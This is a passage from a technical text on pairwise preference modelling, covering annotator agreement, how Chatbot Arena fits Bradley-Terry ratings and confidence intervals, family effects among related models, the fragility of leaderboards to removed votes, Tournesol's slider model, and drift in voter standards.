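Passing this test is weak evidence when there are few repetitions. With 20 answers per pair, the left-hand side has a standard error of about 0.18 in the 70% cycle, so an excess of 0.1 would usually go unnoticed. Each pair would need about 250 answers for that excess to equal two standard errors. The calculation also treats repeated answers as independent, although people may remember what they chose before.

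The dispute matters less for Bradley-Terry than for theories of rational choice, because Bradley-Terry rules out cycles whatever their cause. But Tversky designed the gambles to provoke cycles and selected people who seemed prone to them, so the experiment shows that cycles are possible without showing that they are common when people compare AI responses.

### Agreement between annotators

With AI responses, researchers more commonly check how often two people choose the same one. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports about 73% agreement among the annotators who provided InstructGPT's training data, and 77% in a separate group. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reports only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers who compared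 its assistant's responses.

Agreement between annotators limits how well any reward model can predict one annotator's choice. Suppose annotators answer independently and agree 73% of the time. If every comparison is equally hard, each annotator sides with the majority view 84% of the time, because 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. If some comparisons are obvious and the rest are coin tosses, each annotator sides with the majority view 73% of the time. Even a perfect reward model would be right between 73% and 84% of the time on these labels. An accuracy of 75% could be close to the best possible or about nine percentage points below it.

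By the same calculation, between 16% and 27% of the labels go against the majority view. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, classifiers beat Bradley-Terry at this level of noise. The simulated noise is only roughly comparable to real disagreement, which can reflect lasting differences in taste as well as mistakes.

Separating noise from lasting differences between judges requires asking the same person the same question twice. *Findings of the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar et al., 2014) reports the results of doing this with judges who ranked translations for an annual competition. They agreed with themselves more often than with one another, but were far from perfectly consistent, so some of the disagreement was noise and some was a lasting difference between judges. The proportions may differ in the comparisons used to train reward models, because translation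 quality is probably less a matter of taste than the quality of a chatbot's advice.

Annotators can agree closely even when the utilities estimated from their choices are wrong. If they all favor longer or more confident answers, they will agree with one another, and a reward model can predict their choices accurately by learning the same bias.

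## Evidence from deployed rating systems

Public rating systems collect far more votes than experiments do, from people who choose their own questions. Researchers can use these votes to test whether one utility per item predicts real choices, which they can't do with simulations. The true utilities are unknown, so researchers have to check whether utilities fitted to some votes predict other votes.

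### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, a free website for comparing language models, opened in spring 2023 and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a prompt and reads answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can then continue the conversation or choose one of four votes: the first answer is better, the second is better, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports 240,000 votes from about 90,000 people by January 2024. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) gives a later total of over three million votes.

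The site initially used Elo updates, with a constant K that set how far each vote moved the two models' ratings. On the Elo scale, a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1, so one unit of utility is about 174 points.

*Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, explains why the group switched from Elo updates to a Bradley-Terry fit that December. Elo updates give recent games the most weight, which suits chess because players' strength changes. Most language models on the site stay the same, and LMSYS had every vote on file, so it could fit the ratings to all the votes at once and ignore their order.

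Elo ratings also never converge. With K = 4, the estimated gap between two equally good models would keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 26 points, however many votes they received. LMSYS had reduced this fluctuation by averaging over 1,000 random orderings of the votes, but the confidence intervals it calculated from those orderings were too wide. After LMSYS switched to a Bradley-Terry model, the average ratings and the ranking hardly changed, but the intervals were now wider for models with few votes.

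The new fit assumes that a model never changes, so LMSYS stopped pooling votes for different versions of GPT-4. The March 2023 version was rated 1201 and the June version 1152, which implies that the older version would beat the newer one 57% of the time. But the March version had been off the site since June, so it was never compared with models added later, and the voters might have changed. LMSYS put it back on the site to check, and it still did well in its first 1,000 new votes.

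### Weights, intervals and ranks

Arena shows some pairs more often than others. Chiang and colleagues describe a rule that favours the pairs for which one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty about the win rate. They weight each vote by one divided by the probability of showing that pair, so the fit converges to the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true win rates, with all pairs counted equally.

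According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, the site now samples public models mostly uniformly, with extra votes for new and leading ones. Arena's claim that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities is too strong, because no weight can make up for a pair that could never be sampled, such as a retired model and its successor. Equal weighting also doesn't correct for false assumptions in the Bradley-Terry model.

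There are two common ways to calculate the intervals. The *bootstrap* samples votes from the record with replacement to make a new record of the same size, refits the model, and repeats this many times to measure how much the ratings vary. The *sandwich* formula needs only one fit. It estimates the covariance of the utilities as H†GH†, where H is the Hessian and G is the sum of the squared gradients of the individual votes. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, G is close to H and the formula reduces to the H† of the earlier theory. If the model is wrong, G still measures the actual noise, so the intervals remain valid for the closest Bradley-Terry model.

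LMSYS first used the bootstrap to compute confidence intervals. Chiang and colleagues chose the sandwich formula because it gave narrower intervals in large simulated samples. LMArena later replaced the bootstrap in its ranking software with a direct formula, partly for speed.

Arena also uses the intervals to give each model a best and a worst possible rank. If three models have intervals of 1490–1510, 1484–1500 and 1464–1476, either of the first two could be first or second, but the third can only be third. Arena calls two models tied if their ranges of ranks overlap. Overlap is weak evidence of a tie, because when two independent 95% intervals of equal width just touch, the gap between the models is 2.8 times its standard error.

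### Near-copies

Giving each model a single utility is a strong assumption, because it means that two models' results against all other models determine how often one should beat the other. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using 1.8 million Arena votes cast on 129 models between April 2023 and August 2024. They expected it to fail for closely related models. Two versions of a model answer in much the same way, so a voter compares them on the few details that differ, and the better version should win more reliably than its overall lead suggests. In Thurstone's terms, the impressions made by the two answers are correlated, and the shared noise cancels out.

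Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, but their results against other models implied a win rate of 60.3%. The sampling error of the 64.7% figure is only about half a percentage point.

To measure the effect across all models, Bakshi and colleagues set the log-odds of a win to k(u_i − u_j), where k = 1 for unrelated models, and fitted k together with the utilities. They left out ties and any pair with fewer than 50 decisive votes.

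| Relation | Pairs | k | 95% interval | k in 2025 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.17 |

A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76% and a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%. The last column comes from 135,634 votes on newer models. There are too few votes to establish each multiplier separately, but plain Bradley-Terry does not fit the votes as a whole.

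Timing doesn't seem to explain the pattern, even though the site often pairs a new model with its predecessor soon after launch. Giving every model a separate utility each week left the multipliers almost unchanged, and unrelated models that joined within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. Adjusting for the mix of prompts also made little difference.

How ties are counted matters more. Voters declared a tie, or called both answers bad, in 44% of votes between versions and 35% of votes between unrelated models. When Bakshi and colleagues counted each tie as half a win, as Arena does, the three multipliers fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06, so the effect on the published ratings is smaller than the original multipliers suggest.

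The cause of the family effect is less certain. Pairs with similarly worded answers had more decisive votes in both datasets, but similar wording accounted for nearly all of the family effect only in the 2025 data, not in the 2024 data. Votes also can't show whether the noise is shared within each person's judgement or whether voters differ in their taste for features that related models have in common.

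Bakshi and colleagues tried a correction with four to six extra parameters that adjust the decisiveness and the frequency of ties. One version uses the family relations and the other the similarity of the answers. On held-out votes from the 2024 data, the family version reduced the average loss by about 0.1%, almost entirely by predicting ties better. The uncorrected fit put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to even, and correcting the decisiveness alone roughly halved that error. When they applied the corrections, without refitting them, to new models, any improvement in the head-to-head odds was too small to establish.

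The family correction barely changed the leaderboard order. It shifted a model's rating by 2.2 Elo points on average and 8 at most, and no two models from the same family swapped places. About 89% of the votes were between models from different families, whose utilities the correction hardly affects. A positive multiplier also widens a utility gap without reversing it, so this failure of Bradley-Terry does not create cycles.

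A lab that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one should still ask people to compare the two directly. In simulations from the fitted model, win rates inferred from votes against other opponents stayed about 2.5 percentage points off, no matter how many votes there were. Considering sampling error alone, roughly 400 direct votes would match that accuracy.

The same problem could affect reward models, because two responses from the same language model are near-copies. Bakshi and colleagues found a multiplier of 1.17 for such pairs in human comparisons of summaries. The effect did not appear in the training split of that dataset alone, so it is unclear whether reward models have this problem.

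### How few votes can change the leader

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change first place. Trying every possible group of votes would take far too long, so they used an approximation. If y is the result of a vote between i and j, with 1 for a win by i, and p is the predicted chance of that win, removing the vote changes the fitted utilities by about

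−H†(e_i − e_j)(y − p).

They calculated what this does to the gap between two models, removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, and refitted the model to the rest. The refit confirms every reversal they report, though the method can miss a smaller group of votes that would also reverse the order. Surprising results that involve one of the two leaders usually affect the ranking most.

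Removing two of the 57,477 votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first. It had been just behind GPT-4-0125-preview, another version of the same model. The two removed votes were one loss to the model ranked 43rd and one to the model ranked 45th.

| Dataset | Votes removed to change the leader | Share | Votes removed to change the group tied for first |
|---|---|---|---|
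| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% | 29 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% | 75 |
| Vision Arena (images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% | 125 |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% | 160 |
| Search Arena (web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% | 25 |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% | 92 |

The last column uses ranks based on bootstrap intervals, which allow several models to share first place. These ranks were usually more stable but could still change, because some model is often near the cutoff for the top group.

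The result for Chatbot Arena is less alarming than it sounds, because the top two models were practically tied, as any reasonable interval would have shown. Huang and colleagues also removed 1% of the votes at random, 100 times, and the leader changed in 23 of those trials. Removing a random share f of the votes typically moves an estimate by √f times its standard error. A 23% chance of a change therefore implies that the lead was only about 7% of its standard error.

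But a lead can be far larger than its standard error and still depend on a small share of the votes. Suppose A wins 5,200 of 10,000 direct votes against B. A's lead is four standard errors above an even split, but removing 401 of A's wins, about 4% of the votes, puts B ahead. With a million votes and the same win rate, A's lead would be 40 standard errors, and removing about 4% of the votes would still reverse it. Sampling error, the variation expected across new random samples, shrinks as votes accumulate, but the share of votes that must be removed to reverse the result depends on the win rate, not the number of votes.

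This helps explain why MT-bench was the most robust of the language-model datasets despite having few votes. It covers only six models, and GPT-4 had a clear lead. Huang and colleagues point to its 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, which may also have helped. However, a narrow lead is enough to make first place fragile even when every result is recorded correctly. In professional basketball, where results don't depend on votes, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

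The votes that this method finds are worth inspecting, but they shouldn't be deleted just because they are surprising. The model predicts some upsets, and deleting only those that lower one competitor's rating would bias the ratings in its favour.

### Tournesol

Tournesol's volunteers compare pairs of videos, using a slider to show which one should be recommended more widely and by how much. They can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, such as reliability and clarity. *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021) describes a continuous slider from 0 to 100. The platform later adopted 21 positions, corresponding to answers from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.1.

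Tournesol's first version used a loss designed for yes-or-no answers, with the slider position in place of the result. If a volunteer left the slider in the middle, the loss for that comparison was log 2 whatever the utilities were, so judging two videos equally good had no effect on the estimates. Hoang and colleagues noticed the problem, and the uniform root law that Tournesol later adopted solves it. Under that law, a middle answer adds log(sinh t / t) to the loss, where t is the utility gap. This term is lowest at t = 0, so the answer pulls the two utilities together. The Gaussian prior keeps the utilities finite and limits the effect of a misclick.

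Because volunteers disagree, Tournesol estimates separate scores for each one before producing a shared score. In the 2021 version, a volunteer who had compared a video three times had half the maximum influence on its shared score, and one who had compared it nine times had 75%. With many active volunteers, the shared score approaches the median of their individual scores, which makes it hard for the few people who supplied most of the ratings to dominate. The comparison graph was also uneven, with a dense centre and many videos only weakly linked to the rest.

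In the data, people use the slider very differently. Two volunteers rated similar videos, but one stayed close to the middle while the other often gave extreme answers. The model would treat this as a difference in taste. Under the uniform law, an average answer of 0.2 corresponds to a utility gap of about 0.6, and an average of 0.8 to a gap of 5.

The cautious volunteer may also violate the model itself. The uniform law predicts that a person's answers will have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.58 whatever the utilities are, so no choice of utilities can fit someone who nearly always stays close to the middle. Hoang and colleagues proposed learning each person's rating style, which would be a better remedy than a single root law for everyone. These data describe differences between volunteers, and measuring how consistent each one is over time would take repeated comparisons.

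### Real votes and the assumptions behind the error rates

Arena adjusts its choice of pairs as votes come in, so even the recent error bounds for irregular graphs don't strictly apply to it. The likelihood is still valid, as Bakshi and colleagues point out, because the choice of pairs depends only on votes already recorded.

Choosing which results to publish is a more direct source of bias. *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticised Arena for letting companies test several private versions of a model and release only the best. If ten equally good versions each have a standard error of 10 Elo points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. Arena still allows private tests, but it now marks these models' scores as preliminary until they receive enough votes after release.

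The votes are not independent either. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that about 30% of votes came after an earlier vote in the same session, and one session had at least 118 votes. Newly chosen models can also receive an earlier answer as context, so one comparison can affect the next. In Bakshi and colleagues' data, the variance of the results was 1.71 times what the fitted model predicts for independent votes in 2024, and 1.13 times in 2025. If dependence caused all of the excess variance, standard errors would need to be 31% larger for 2024 and 6% larger for 2025, but some of the excess probably comes from the model's poor fit. The sandwich formula corrects for poor fit but, in its usual form, not for dependence. Resampling whole voters instead of single votes would account for repeated votes by the same person.

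Voters' standards change too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes between unchanged models. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1% across the whole sample. Voters who joined later were harsher from their first vote, and returning voters became harsher over time. The records identify voters only by network address, so some "returning voters" may be different people.

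Relative preferences held steady in 2024, with no trend in the stronger model's share of decisive votes. This is reassuring for Bradley-Terry, which uses only differences between utilities. But the shift can still affect the ratings if the fit counts "both are bad" as a tie. Suppose a model wins 70% of decisive votes against another, and ties and "both are bad" votes together rise from 35% to 43% of the total. If each counts as half a win, the estimated gap falls from 92 to 81 Elo points, although nobody's preference between the two models has changed.

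Comparisons alone could not have revealed the rising standards, because they contain no information about the overall level of the utilities. The "both are bad" button provides some, but what a press of it means changes over time. Chen and colleagues show that using unchanged models as a reference can remove most of this change. When they estimated each month's change in harshness from votes on other models and subtracted it, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points.
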